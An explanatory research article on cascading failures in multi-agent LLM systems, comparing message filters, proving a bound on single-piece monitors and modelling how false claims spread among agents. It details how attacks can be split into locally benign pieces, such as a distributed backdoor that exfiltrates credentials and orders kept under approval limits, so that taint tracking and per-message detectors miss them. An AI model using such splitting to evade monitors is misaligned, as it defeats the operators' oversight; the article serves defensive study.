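# Why cascades in multi-agent LLM systems are hard to detect

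## What is a cascade, and how badly do message filters miss it?

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop. It reads an input, picks a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and continues. It sends its outputs to people or other agents. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a central agent hands out tasks to general or specialised helpers, which lets the system take on more work.

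Agents in a multi-agent system take each other's messages as input, so a false claim or planted instruction that reaches one agent can spread to the rest. A cascade occurs when that influence reinforces itself as it spreads, until the whole system fails. An obvious defense is a message filter, which scores each message or step in isolation. In a large comparison from 2026, four such filters missed most of the attacks.

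### A purchasing system

Suppose a company buys parts through three agents. A researcher agent looks up suppliers and reads their documents, a validator agent checks the findings, and an executor agent places the order and pays. All three can read and write to a shared memory that keeps notes from one order to the next.

Somebody tampers with a supplier's document so that it gives a false new bank account for the supplier. The researcher reads it and writes a note with the new account number to shared memory. The validator looks the supplier up in memory, finds that the order and the note agree, and tells the executor that the details check out. The executor pays, and the system records the payment as a success. When the next order comes, the researcher finds both the note and a completed payment to the same account, which looks like better evidence than the original document.

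The false claim moved through several channels. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four. The communication channel covers messages between agents, here the validator's go-ahead. The memory channel covers the note. The tool channel covers tool calls and their results, such as the text of the supplier's document. The execution channel covers how an agent runs rather than what it writes: the number of tokens (word pieces) it uses, how long it takes, whether it finishes, and whether it throws errors. If the validator normally spends a minute comparing sources and this time finishes in two seconds, the execution channel shows the change, but the wording of its message may not.

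A turn is one round of interaction, in which several agents may act. Research, check and payment could take three turns in one system and one in another, so turn counts from different studies aren't directly comparable. A trace is the ordered record of one run's messages, memory operations, tool calls and actions. A monitor's view is the part of the trace it receives, in whatever form. Monitors rarely receive the whole trace, and a message filter has about the narrowest view possible.

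### What makes it a cascade

Venkatesh and colleagues define a cascade attack as a "self-reinforcing propagation process" in which a hostile or merely "erroneous" influence passes from one agent to the next and from one turn to the next through amplification, persistence and synchronization. It may use one channel or several, and take one turn or many. Because the definition includes errors, a cascade doesn't require an attacker. A researcher agent that made up the account number would set off the same process.

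Amplification happens when agents further down the line reuse corrupted material, as the validator does with the note and the executor with the validator's confirmation. Persistence means that the material stays in the system, so that a note from Monday's order shapes Thursday's. With synchronization, agents converge on one line of reasoning. The validator should have been an independent check, but it now reasons from the researcher's own note, and its agreement adds nothing. The fourth driver is spread across channels, from a tool output to a memory note to a message to a payment. (The formal definition makes this last one optional, though the authors list it among the four mechanisms behind cascades.)

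Practitioners have their own category for cascades, called "Cascading Failures". It is the eighth entry, ASI08, in a Top 10 for agentic applications that OWASP (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published in December 2025 with help from more than 100 experts. OWASP is known for its ranked lists of software risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise the entry in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives a fuller definition from its release candidate, in which a single fault or malicious event propagates across linked agents and their chained actions amplify the harm. In his example from cyber defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the agents downstream treat its alert as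 authoritative, and their automated playbooks shut down services that nobody was attacking.

The OWASP definition is looser than the one in *CASPIAN*. If the researcher copies a price wrongly and the executor pays it once, two chained actions have turned a small fault into a loss. That seems enough for ASI08, but the *CASPIAN* definition excludes it because there is no feedback loop. The OWASP list also has separate entries for memory poisoning (ASI06) and insecure communication between agents (ASI07), which cover how a bad influence gets in or gets passed on. ASI08 covers the escalation that follows. In practice the categories overlap, and the slide on cascading failures explains the mechanism in almost the same sentences as the slide on memory poisoning.

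The launch post doesn't show how often cascades happen outside the laboratory. It describes its ten entries as the "lived experience" of early adopters and attaches a named incident or exploit to six of them, but not to ASI08, the entry on cascades.

In a cascade, unlike a single-agent failure, the harm depends on what other agents do next. If the tampered document had led the researcher to email a confidential file to a stranger, the failure would be serious but would involve only one agent, and the outgoing email would contain the evidence. If the researcher misread a price and the validator rejected it after checking the catalogue, the error would reach one other agent and stop there. Adversa AI, a security vendor, argues that errors travel further among agents than in conventional software because agents communicate in natural language. In conventional software, a bug may crash one service,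 and safeguards around that service contain the damage, but agents will accept a false sentence about a bank account as readily as a true one.

Ordinary collaboration is harder to tell apart from a cascade. Agents in a healthy system also reuse one another's notes, repeat one another's claims and agree. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, benign collaboration may raise the intensity of interaction for a while, but without sustained coupling between the agents or persistent spread over channels. If they are right, the difference lies in a pattern over time, and the validator's sentence "the details check out" reads the same in both cases. SC Media reports that OWASP's description of cascading failures includes symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread from one tenant (one customer of a shared system) to another. A monitor has to watch more than one message to observe either symptom.

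### How to score a filter

A filter scores each message by how suspicious it looks. The operator sets a threshold, and any message that scores above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign traffic, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of benign cases that the filter flags.

The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of tampered orders a filter flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of honest ones. Suppose the purchasing company keeps traces of 100 honest orders and 50 tampered ones. It sets the threshold so that the filter flags 5 of the honest orders, then counts how many tampered ones the filter flags. If it flags 18, the detection rate is 18 out of 50, or 0.36. A detector that guessed at random would score 0.05.

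AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign case. For example, 2 attacks and 5 benign orders make 10 pairs, and if the attack scores higher in 7 of them, the AUROC is 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of a company's orders.

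The early detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags within five turns of injection, the moment when the harmful material enters. If the company's filter flags 12 of the 50 tampered orders that soon, the rate is 0.24. An alarm on turn 20 would still count towards the ordinary detection rate, even though the executor may already have paid on turn 3.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is generous. A company with 1,000 orders a day, 2 of them tampered with, would get about 50 false alarms a day and, at a detection rate of 0.36, an average of fewer than one true alarm.

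### What the filters caught

Venkatesh and colleagues built a detector, also called CASPIAN, which estimates how strongly each agent influences each of the others. For comparison, they also tested existing defences, including four message filters. They took 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, 558 with an attack and 169 without. TAMAS supplied 300 attacks and 100 benign scenarios, and ACIArena supplied 258 attacks and 69 benign tasks in mathematics and coding.

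The attacks fall into three groups. In 238 scenarios, the attack manipulates intent, so the meaning of the agents' communication drifts. In another 80, it works through tools and memory, and in the remaining 240, several agents fail together. Every scenario ran in AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, which are frameworks, or software kits for connecting agents. The runs produced 2,908 traces. The agents in the main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

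The four filters examine very little. The perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds a string of tokens, so it flags unusual text regardless of the instructions the text contains. The other three look for malicious content in a message. Prompt Guard 2 is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails for agents. JailGuard targets prompt-based attacks in general, and PromptArmor targets prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read. Venkatesh and colleagues classify these three as message-level filters.

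They report the comparison for two of the frameworks, AutoGen and LLM Debate:

| Filter | Detection at 5% false alarms: AutoGen | Detection at 5% false alarms: LLM Debate | Early detection: AutoGen | Early detection: LLM Debate | AUROC: AutoGen | AUROC: LLM Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.132 | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.578 | 0.533 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.618 | 0.579 |
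| JailGuard | 0.326 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.166 | 0.630 | 0.586 |
| PromptArmor | 0.361 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.207 | 0.664 | 0.622 |

Each framework has 558 attack traces, which is consistent with the widths of the published confidence intervals. On AutoGen, PromptArmor was the best of the four filters, catching roughly 201 attacks and missing 357. Perplexity caught about 74. On LLM Debate, the 95% interval for perplexity's AUROC runs from 0.484 to 0.582, so the filter may do no better than chance there. Early detection rates are even lower. PromptArmor flagged a quarter of the AutoGen attacks within five turns, though the paper is inconsistent about whether those turns are counted from injection (main text) or from the onset of the cascade (a table in the appendix).

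The filters could look worse than they are because of how their message scores were combined. Each message in a trace has its own score, but a detection rate per trace requires one score per trace. The paper's own detector uses the strongest evidence anywhere in the trace, but the paper doesn't specify the rule used for the filters. If it was the highest message score there too, every extra message in a benign run added another chance of a false alarm, and the threshold had to go up to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Another way of combining the scores might have caught some of the missed attacks. The people who ran the filters had also built the competing detector, and all the attacks come from two benchmarks. Still, the shortfall is large and appears in all four filters and both frameworks.

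The table doesn't show why the filters miss so much, because it gives one figure per filter for all kinds of attack combined. There are three possible explanations, and each would call for a different fix.

The individual messages may look harmless. Honest suppliers change banks, and they announce it in much the same words as the tampered document. A filter strict enough to block the tampered announcement would also block honest ones, and better training on single messages would not help.

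The evidence may also exist but be scattered across channels. In the purchasing system, the validator's confirmation rests on the researcher's note, which rests on one unchecked document. To see this, a monitor has to combine a tool output, a memory entry and a message, but a filter sees only one of them at a time. Filters do slightly worse on LLM Debate, even though agents there influence one another mostly through messages. So does every other method in the comparison, which the paper attributes to the more distributed way in which debating agents interact. This is at most a hint that reading more channels may not be enough if the evidence is also spread over many agents.

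The last candidate is timing. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour may still reflect an injection from many turns earlier. The purchasing company might file the false note in March and pay on it in June, when the document that would explain the payment is long out of view. Or the document, note, confirmation and payment may all occur within a single turn, so that the money is gone before a monitor has enough evidence to flag the problem.

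## How can every message look harmless when the whole is harmful?

Suppose the purchasing company requires a person to approve any purchase above €10,000. A tampered document leads its agents to place three orders of €4,000 each with the same front company. A filter that checks one order at a time correctly passes all three, because the rule allows a €4,000 order. But the company has now spent €12,000 without approval. This is harm by composition, because only the total breaks the rule.

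Messages can be harmful in combination even if none of them contains a lie or code. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of unremarkable facts. In their example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists what each customer number bought, and a third contains insurance claims. Anyone who queries all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one, even though each answer is true and harmless by itself.

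The agents in these scenarios could refuse to answer. When they only reasoned step by step before deciding, those running on Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-pro refused just 31% to 39% of the questions that fed a sensitive inference. Agents that also tried to infer what the questioner already knew refused 89% to 97%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell to between 53% and 62%, from 65% to 76% with lighter defences. (The questioner began with a correct plan of whom to ask, so the leak rates are closer to an upper bound than to what a real snoop would manage.)

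Harmless-looking messages can also add up to harm with only one agent. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who spreads a destructive command over several requests to the same agent. The last request refers only to things the user defined in earlier ones, so a check that reads it alone can't tell what the agent is about to run.

In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) study the multi-agent version, which they call a distributed backdoor. Several agents each contribute one piece of text to a shared workspace. A final agent joins the pieces into a program and runs it, sending credentials to the attacker. The attacker controls the content of the pieces but not the monitor. They ask when a monitor that reads one piece at a time still has any evidence of the attack.

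### Splitting an attack can leave clues

Splitting an attack into pieces doesn't necessarily hide it. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four poisoned tools each added one piece of a program to their normal output. In 428 of 2,082 runs, which covered five language models and two sets of tools, a component outside the agents assembled and executed the program after the agents had finished.

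Nobody could have worked out the program from any one piece, but a detector that scored a single tool output at a time still caught 93.7% of the 428 attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and all of them when it could also use the length of the output. A detector that read the whole run so far caught about as many. The pieces made the tool outputs longer, and their characters didn't look like those of ordinary output, so the detector could flag the attacks even though it couldn't tell what the program would do.

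The researchers then rewrote the pieces in the recorded runs to read more like ordinary words. The single-output detector now caught 77.8%, or 30.4% without using length. Even the lower rate is far above the false-alarm rate, so the rewriting did not fully hide the pieces.

Asking about harm directly worked much worse. Fernandez Arias and colleagues gave two small off-the-shelf language models whole runs containing the conspicuous version of the pieces and asked whether each run was safe. One model called nearly everything safe and the other called most runs unsafe. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the successful detector had been trained on labelled runs and these two models hadn't. But the agents behaved normally at every step, so there was little bad behaviour for the models to find, even though the runs contained plenty of unusual text for the detector to pick up.

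A piece of an attack can look harmless but still look different from ordinary traffic, so a check for unusual traffic can catch an attack that a check for harmful content misses.

### Two definitions

Hu and Wang give each question its own definition. Both definitions start from the view v, which is what the monitor can read of a piece. If the piece x is an order, v(x) might be only its amount. The harm test h returns 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Its input can be v(x), a single piece as the monitor reads it, or C, the object that the pieces form when combined.

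An attack with K pieces, x₁ to x_K, is locally benign for the view v if

h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every piece xᵢ, and h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1.

In the purchasing example, h checks whether an unapproved purchase exceeds €10,000. It returns 0 for each €4,000 order and 1 for the €12,000 total. Whether the attack is locally benign depends on the view v. If the monitor's view of each order included the running total for that supplier, h would return 1 for the third order, and the same attack would no longer be locally benign.

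A monitor can flag whatever is rare instead of applying h. Suppose only one in ten of the company's honest orders is above €3,000. A filter that flags a random half of the orders above €3,000 will flag 5% of honest orders. It will also catch each of the three €4,000 orders with a probability of one half, even though all three are harmless by the rule.

How well a monitor can do this depends on how much the attacker's orders, as a group, differ from honest ones. Total variation distance measures that difference. To calculate it, we sort both groups into the same bands, find the bands that hold a larger share of the attack orders than of the honest ones, and add up the differences in share. The result is 0 if the two groups have the same mix and 1 if they don't overlap.

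Now compare the three €4,000 orders with a patient attacker, who spreads the €12,000 over more orders, in sizes close to the company's usual mix:

| Order size | Honest orders | Three orders of €4,000 | Patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 60% | 0% | 57% |
| €1,000 to €3,000 | 30% | 0% | 32% |
| €3,000 to €10,000 | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| Distance from honest orders | – | 0.90 | 0.03 |

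The €4,000 orders have an excess only in the top band, where it is 90 percentage points (100% minus 10%). The patient attacker's excess totals 3 points, with 2 in the middle band and 1 in the top band.

An attack is ε-locally indistinguishable if this distance is at most ε (epsilon, a small number) for every piece. Each piece is compared with honest traffic at the same point in the sequence. The patient attacker is 0.03-locally indistinguishable to a monitor that sees only order sizes.

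### The bound and its proof

From the definition of local indistinguishability, Hu and Wang derive a limit on every detector that decides from one observation:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance ≤ ε.

The proof takes a few lines. Let o be something the monitor might observe, such as "an order between €3,000 and €10,000". Let A(o) be the probability of seeing o in an attack and B(o) the probability of seeing it in honest traffic. Whatever happens inside a detector, its effect comes down to one number for each observation: φ(o), the probability that it flags o, which lies between 0 and 1. The detection rate is then the sum of φ(o)A(o) over all possible observations, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of φ(o)B(o). Subtracting the second from the first gives

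detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ φ(o) × [A(o) − B(o)].

Keeping only the terms where o is more common in attacks cannot decrease the sum, because the other terms are negative or zero. Setting φ(o) to 1 in the remaining terms cannot decrease it either, because φ(o) never exceeds 1. The sum is then the total excess of A over B, which is the total variation distance and is at most ε by assumption.

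With ε = 0.03 and a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that reads one message at a time can catch at most 8% of the attack messages. Random guessing would catch 5%.

Even the best real detector may catch less than the 8% ceiling. Against the patient attacker, a detector limited to 5% false alarms does best by flagging half of the orders in the top band, which catches 5.5% of the attack orders. To get the full 3-point gap between the share of attack orders caught and the share of honest orders stopped, it would have to flag every order above €1,000, catching 43% of the attack orders and stopping 40% of the honest ones.

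A larger model, more training data or a better prompt would change φ, but the proof holds for every φ. It therefore applies to LLM judges as well as keyword lists, provided they decide from the message alone. If a judge also looked up the supplier in a company register, the distance would have to be recalculated to include that information. The bound also applies to each piece separately, so a filter that checks every piece has more chances to detect the harm, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

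Local benignness makes an attack a case of composition, because the harm is in the whole and in none of the pieces. The proof doesn't rely on this property. The three €4,000 orders and the patient attacker's orders are all locally benign, but the first three are easy to catch, while the patient attacker's are almost impossible to catch by size alone because the bound protects only that attack.

For real attacks, then, the size of ε matters. In the comparison by Venkatesh and colleagues, PromptArmor missed most attacks but still did much better than guessing, which would hardly be possible if every message had perfectly imitated honest traffic. It is unclear how closely the messages did imitate it, because scores for whole traces don't translate into a distance for single messages.

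### Hiding the clues one by one

A monitor's benchmark score doesn't show what the monitor picked up on. Hu and Wang demonstrate this on R-Judge, a benchmark for judging safety risks in recorded agent runs. They trained a classifier only on the length of each run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.940, nearly as good as a classifier that read the content. When they gave the attacks the same length as the benign runs, the length-based classifier's AUROC fell to 0.5.

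The main experiment therefore used a test bed in which the clues could be controlled. It is based on Collaborative Shadows, an attack already published by other researchers. The assembled attack stays the same and is always split into three pieces. Only the amount of the attack that a single piece reveals changes.

The tests covered two kinds of narrow monitor. Taint tracking, an old technique in software security, labels data from an untrusted source and raises an alarm if the labelled data reaches a sensitive action along a path the monitor can follow. In the purchasing system, it would label the account number in the supplier's document and raise an alarm if the labelled number ended up in a payment. The other, a statistical detector, scores one piece at a time on features such as its length, its vocabulary and how random its characters look.

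The scores are AUROCs, averaged over five random seeds. A range covers several versions of the attack with similar clues.

| What a single piece still shows | Taint tracking | Single-piece detector |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable data path and odd-looking text | 1.000 | 0.859–0.869 |
| Odd-looking text, but no traceable path | 0.500 | 0.922–1.000 |
| Text made up largely of ordinary words | 0.500 | 0.633–0.705 |
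| Ordinary sentences (locally benign) | 0.500 | 0.602 |

Taint tracking fails first because it relies only on a structured field, the first clue the researchers removed. It doesn't assess the text. When an attack travels in a structured field that the monitor follows, it always triggers the rule. When the same content travels in free text, the monitor has no labelled field to follow, so the rule passes attacks and honest traffic alike and scores exactly 0.5.

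The single-piece detector doesn't depend on the path. Its score rises just as taint tracking collapses, because some of the versions without a path contain the strangest-looking text, and it falls only when ordinary words replace that text. If the researchers had cleaned up the wording first and left the path in place, the two monitors would presumably have failed in the opposite order. A control monitor that reads the joined pieces, with a planted marker to help it find them, scores 1.000 in all four rows, so the attack was still present in every one.

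Hu and Wang also let agents carry out the attack, with the monitors able to block it. They used four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and 50 runs per condition, and they set the monitors to allow 5% false alarms. Without a monitor, the locally benign attack succeeded in 29 of 50 runs on Llama-3.1-8B, in 39 on Qwen2.5-7B, and in all 50 on each of the two larger Qwen models. Taint tracking stopped every attack that had a traceable path and none that lacked one. The single-piece detector stopped every attack whose text still looked odd. Against locally benign pieces, neither monitor made any difference to the success rate on any of the four models. (The researchers left out a fifth model, Mistral-7B, because it hardly ever completed the attack even with nothing in its way.)

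### How close did the pieces come to ordinary traffic?

These runs show that two particular monitors failed. Showing that every single-piece monitor must fail would require knowing that ε was small, and Hu and Wang didn't estimate the distance directly. They report AUROC, which they point out is informative in only one direction. The bound implies that no single-piece detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + ε, so a high AUROC proves that the pieces differ from ordinary traffic, but a low one may only mean that the detector used the wrong features.

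The AUROC of 0.602 in the last row of the table is slightly above chance. If that difference isn't noise (the scores varied by about 0.07 between seeds), the distance was at least 0.10, and the bound would allow a detection rate of 15% or more at 5% false alarms. The detector caught only 2% to 3% of locally benign attacks, whether the researchers allowed 1%, 5% or 10% false alarms. At the two higher settings, flagging at random would have caught more. The detector therefore fell well short of the bound, and a better one may have been possible.

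In a related test, every piece carried a slice of the program inside an ordinary report. The statistical detector scored between 0.475 and 0.504, about chance level, but a simple probe that checked each piece for fragments of code scored 1.000. Hu and Wang report this themselves and treat the perfect score as an artefact of how they built the test. Still, the result shows that one detector can score at chance even when the pieces are very easy to distinguish.

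A test with different numbers of pieces supports the same conclusion. With two, three or five pieces, the single-piece detector caught no attacks and had an AUROC of 0.000, which means it ranked every attack as less suspicious than every benign case. Reversing the ranking would have made the detector perfect. An operator has no obvious reason to flag the most innocent-looking messages, so the attack would probably work in practice, but its success would come from the reversed ranking rather than from the bound. With ten pieces, the AUROC rose to 0.972 and the detector caught 90% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that its result is robust to the number of pieces.

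### A trained detector from outside

A fairer test uses a detector and a benchmark that other people made. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and chat. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which a tool returns text with planted instructions. One of its included defences is a classifier from the security company ProtectAI, which reads each tool output separately and stops the agent if it detects an injection.

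Hu and Wang first tested this detector on an attack that was only split into pieces, and it separated the pieces from honest tool outputs with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When they made each piece benign on its own, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level. Attack pieces then scored 0.046 on average, against 0.049 for honest tool outputs, and the detector caught none of the attacks at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. Joining the texts end to end didn't help the detector, but a monitor that tested whether the pieces fit together as one object separated attacks from honest outputs perfectly.

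This is better evidence than the home-made detector provides, but the ProtectAI classifier isn't a strong example of its kind. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that it raised too many false alarms and kept agents from finishing their tasks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed AgentDojo's tasks to obtain tool outputs that were certain to be clean and others with a planted injection, then ran fifteen detectors on both. At its default setting, the ProtectAI version that AgentDojo cites flagged 30.1% of the clean outputs, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. When the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 0.5% of the injections, none of which had been split.

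So the detector that fell to chance on locally benign pieces was also close to useless at low false-alarm rates on the easier problem. Its 0.82 to 0.84 on simple splitting shows that it could rank pieces, but that isn't enough to guard an agent. Other detectors did far better in the same test, and the best one Liu tried, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections at 1% false alarms. That was over a hundred times as many as the first detector caught, though both read the same tool outputs, one at a time. Hu and Wang didn't try any of the stronger detectors on their locally benign pieces. Those detectors might also have failed, since Liu's injections are explicit instructions to the agent and locally benign pieces contain no such instructions, but the AgentDojo result alone can't show whether they would have.

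### What the bound leaves open

The bound is mathematical and doesn't depend on these experiments. It holds for any attack and any view, as long as ε is the true distance. The experiments are there to show that attacks with a small ε exist and do damage, and they cover a narrow range. In the main ones, the attack has three pieces and finishes within a single episode. The pieces always form a program that sends data out. Hu and Wang chose programs because it is clear when a program exists and when it runs. They exclude longer attacks, attackers who adapt fully to the monitor, and harm that isn't code from their main claim.

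The cascade that began with a false bank account is one of the cases outside it, because honest agents repeat a false claim and nobody cuts anything into pieces. The bound would still apply if their messages were close enough to those about a genuine change of bank. They probably are, but that is a guess about ε, which none of these experiments measures.

The bound also doesn't rule out detection by a monitor with a different view. The patient attacker's orders are nearly impossible to detect individually, but a monitor that adds up the unapproved orders from each supplier will reach €12,000 however the attacker splits them. In Hu and Wang's runs, a monitor that read the pieces after they were joined and decoded blocked every attack, though the researchers had told it which family of encodings to expect.

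But a different view isn't necessarily better. The proof doesn't depend on the observation o being a single message, so it also holds when o is an entire trace. Even a monitor that reads everything can't tell attacks from honest work if their traces look alike. Reading more helps only if the extra material contains something that distinguishes the two and the monitor can interpret it.

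## How is the evidence spread over agents and channels?

In the purchasing company, no agent holds all the evidence against the false bank account. The researcher has the supplier's document but takes no part in the payment, the executor makes the payment without seeing the document, and the validator sees only an order and a note. None of the three is hostile, and each does what its role requires, so a monitor that looks for a misbehaving agent won't find one.

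### How a claim loses its source

The account number passes through four texts on its way to the bank:

- The supplier's document: "Please pay all future invoices to our new account."
- The researcher's note: "The supplier's account number has changed."
- The validator's message: "The account details match our records."
- The payment record: "Paid to the verified account."

Each sentence fairly summarizes the information the agent had. But the note leaves out that the number came from a letter, and the validator's message leaves out the note. The payment record now contains the word "verified", although nobody has checked anything outside the system.

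By then, repetition looks like confirmation. Suppose one in 100 letters announcing a new account is forged. If the validator phoned the supplier, and such calls missed one forgery in 100, one letter in 10,000 would be a forgery that got through. If the validator instead compared the account number with a note copied from the same letter, it would catch no forgeries, and one letter in 100 would be a forgery that got through. The validator could send the executor exactly the same message after either check.

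Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this loss in general terms in *SoK*, a systematization of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Besides its content, a message between agents has a sender, an origin, a purpose and a certain authority. They argue that even when every exchange is valid, a run can become unsafe if a summary, memory update or delegation drops one of these and a later decision needs it.

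The purchasing company loses three of them. The origin disappears when the researcher leaves the letter out of its note. The purpose changes because the researcher filed the number to keep the supplier's record up to date, and the executor uses it to release money. Finally, the outsider who wrote the letter had no authority to redirect a payment, but the request reaches the executor in the name of the validator, which does have that authority.

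Yang and colleagues use a similar case as their running example. Outside material enters a system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can write code or send email. The system permits outside material, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the last agent obeys a sender authorized to instruct it. Only someone who traces origin and authority through the whole run can see the violation.

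They treat false agreement as a separate kind of failure, the loss of independence. It doesn't take a conspiracy. Agents that share a model, a prompt, a search tool or one bad source can all make the same mistake, and a vote among five of them may count one opinion five times. Yang and colleagues argue that the content of messages can't establish whether the contributors are independent. If so, a filter that understood each message perfectly would still not know how much the agreement was worth. (All this is a synthesis of published attacks, not a measurement, so it gives no rate at which agents drop a source.)

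### A model of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single false claim travels among honest agents. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. A search for the original statement can miss agents that meet the second condition. For example, the output "Paid to the verified account" may depend on a false account number without repeating it.

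Their model resembles the ones that epidemiologists use for infections. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by turn t, where a turn is one round in which the agents read one another's latest output. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × fᵢ(t).

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The constant δ (delta) is the rate at which they drop it again, through forgetting or correction. The second term covers new adopters, and fᵢ(t) is the probability that at least one of the agents that i reads passes the claim on:

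fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t)).

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The constant β (beta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one turn.

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 in groups where all agents read one another, so an agent that reads one holder of the claim has a 37% probability of adopting it. The probability rises to 60% with two holders and 84% with four. The formula counts the four as separate attempts at persuasion, even if three of them copied the claim from the fourth. The model therefore assumes false confirmation, and the curve's good fit doesn't establish whether agents really give repeated claims this much weight.

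The model also yields a warning criterion. While few agents hold the claim, the factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and fᵢ(t) is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ(t). In the long run, adoption then multiplies by about (1 − δ) + β × ρ(A) each turn. Here A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures how strongly the reading links feed back into one another. The claim grows if the multiplier exceeds 1, which happens when

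β × ρ(A) > δ.

For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. The left side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the estimated δ of 0.025, so the criterion correctly predicts growth. For a chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is 0, so the criterion predicts that the claim will fade. But in the researchers' data, the claim reached about 92% of the agents in a chain, because it moved down the line once and each agent kept it.

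The criterion therefore detects feedback and can miss one-way transmission. Venkatesh and colleagues' definition might not count a one-way chain as a cascade, because nothing in it reinforces itself, even though nearly every agent ends up wrong. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

The model was fitted to data from groups of five agents that ran for five turns, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The claim was a random codeword, and an agent counted as a holder only if it reproduced the codeword exactly. The fitted curves mostly missed the data by a few percentage points, but this is less impressive because each curve had two adjustable constants and only four points to match. On traces from realistic attacks, the typical miss was about 17 points, which is good enough to describe the shape of the spread but not to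 forecast a particular run.

### Six frameworks and three ways in

The experiments on real frameworks are more informative. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks in three arrangements. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order. In a star, a central agent hands out work and collects the results. In a mesh, all agents read a shared conversation.

The first experiment put an ordinary mistake, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, into one agent's standing instructions and measured how many agents had adopted it by the end. The second put a false claim in a single message and tested whether it reached the final product. It compared a bare statement of the claim with two versions that had a cover story, one presented as a routine requirement and the other as a security warning.

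| Framework | Arrangement | Agents that adopted the outdated notice | Tasks spoiled by a claim with a cover story |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 85.0–100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 76.7–100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95.0–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 31.7–51.7% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98.3–100% |

Each system had only three or four agents, but some of them were reviewers, and they didn't stop the notice. This may be too harsh a test, because an agent has good reason to trust its standing instructions, which normally come from the operator.

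The bare claim in a message, by contrast, spoiled almost no tasks in most settings. Its highest success rate was 46.7%, in MetaGPT on mathematical problems. So honest agents do reject many false claims. With the cover story, the same kind of claim usually succeeded, which suggests that the agents were responding to apparent authority. A monitor that reads a single message has the same difficulty, because it can't tell whether a "routine requirement" comes from someone entitled to impose it.

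The spread also depended on where the false claim started. In the two star systems, CrewAI and LangGraph, a claim that started with the central agent reached every agent. When it started with a helper, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The two systems differ by a factor of two or more in the last column of the table despite having the same arrangement, so who reads whom doesn't determine the outcome. Xie and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each framework routes and endorses content.

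They also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. An intervention at step 2 came after 1.0 polluted rounds on average, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. But this measure counts the corrupted output that exists before the intervention, so it would rise with time even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. It shows that a late correction has more to clean up, but not that the agents resist correction.

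### Keeping the source attached

If agents lose track of where a claim came from, software can keep track for them. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts each message before delivery. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each one with a record of claims the layer has already confirmed.

The layer passes claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. The remaining claims are uncertain, and the layer has three modes for handling them. Speed mode labels them as unverified and lets them through, but keeps them out of the confirmed record. Balanced mode looks up those from agents in influential positions, and Strict mode looks up all of them.

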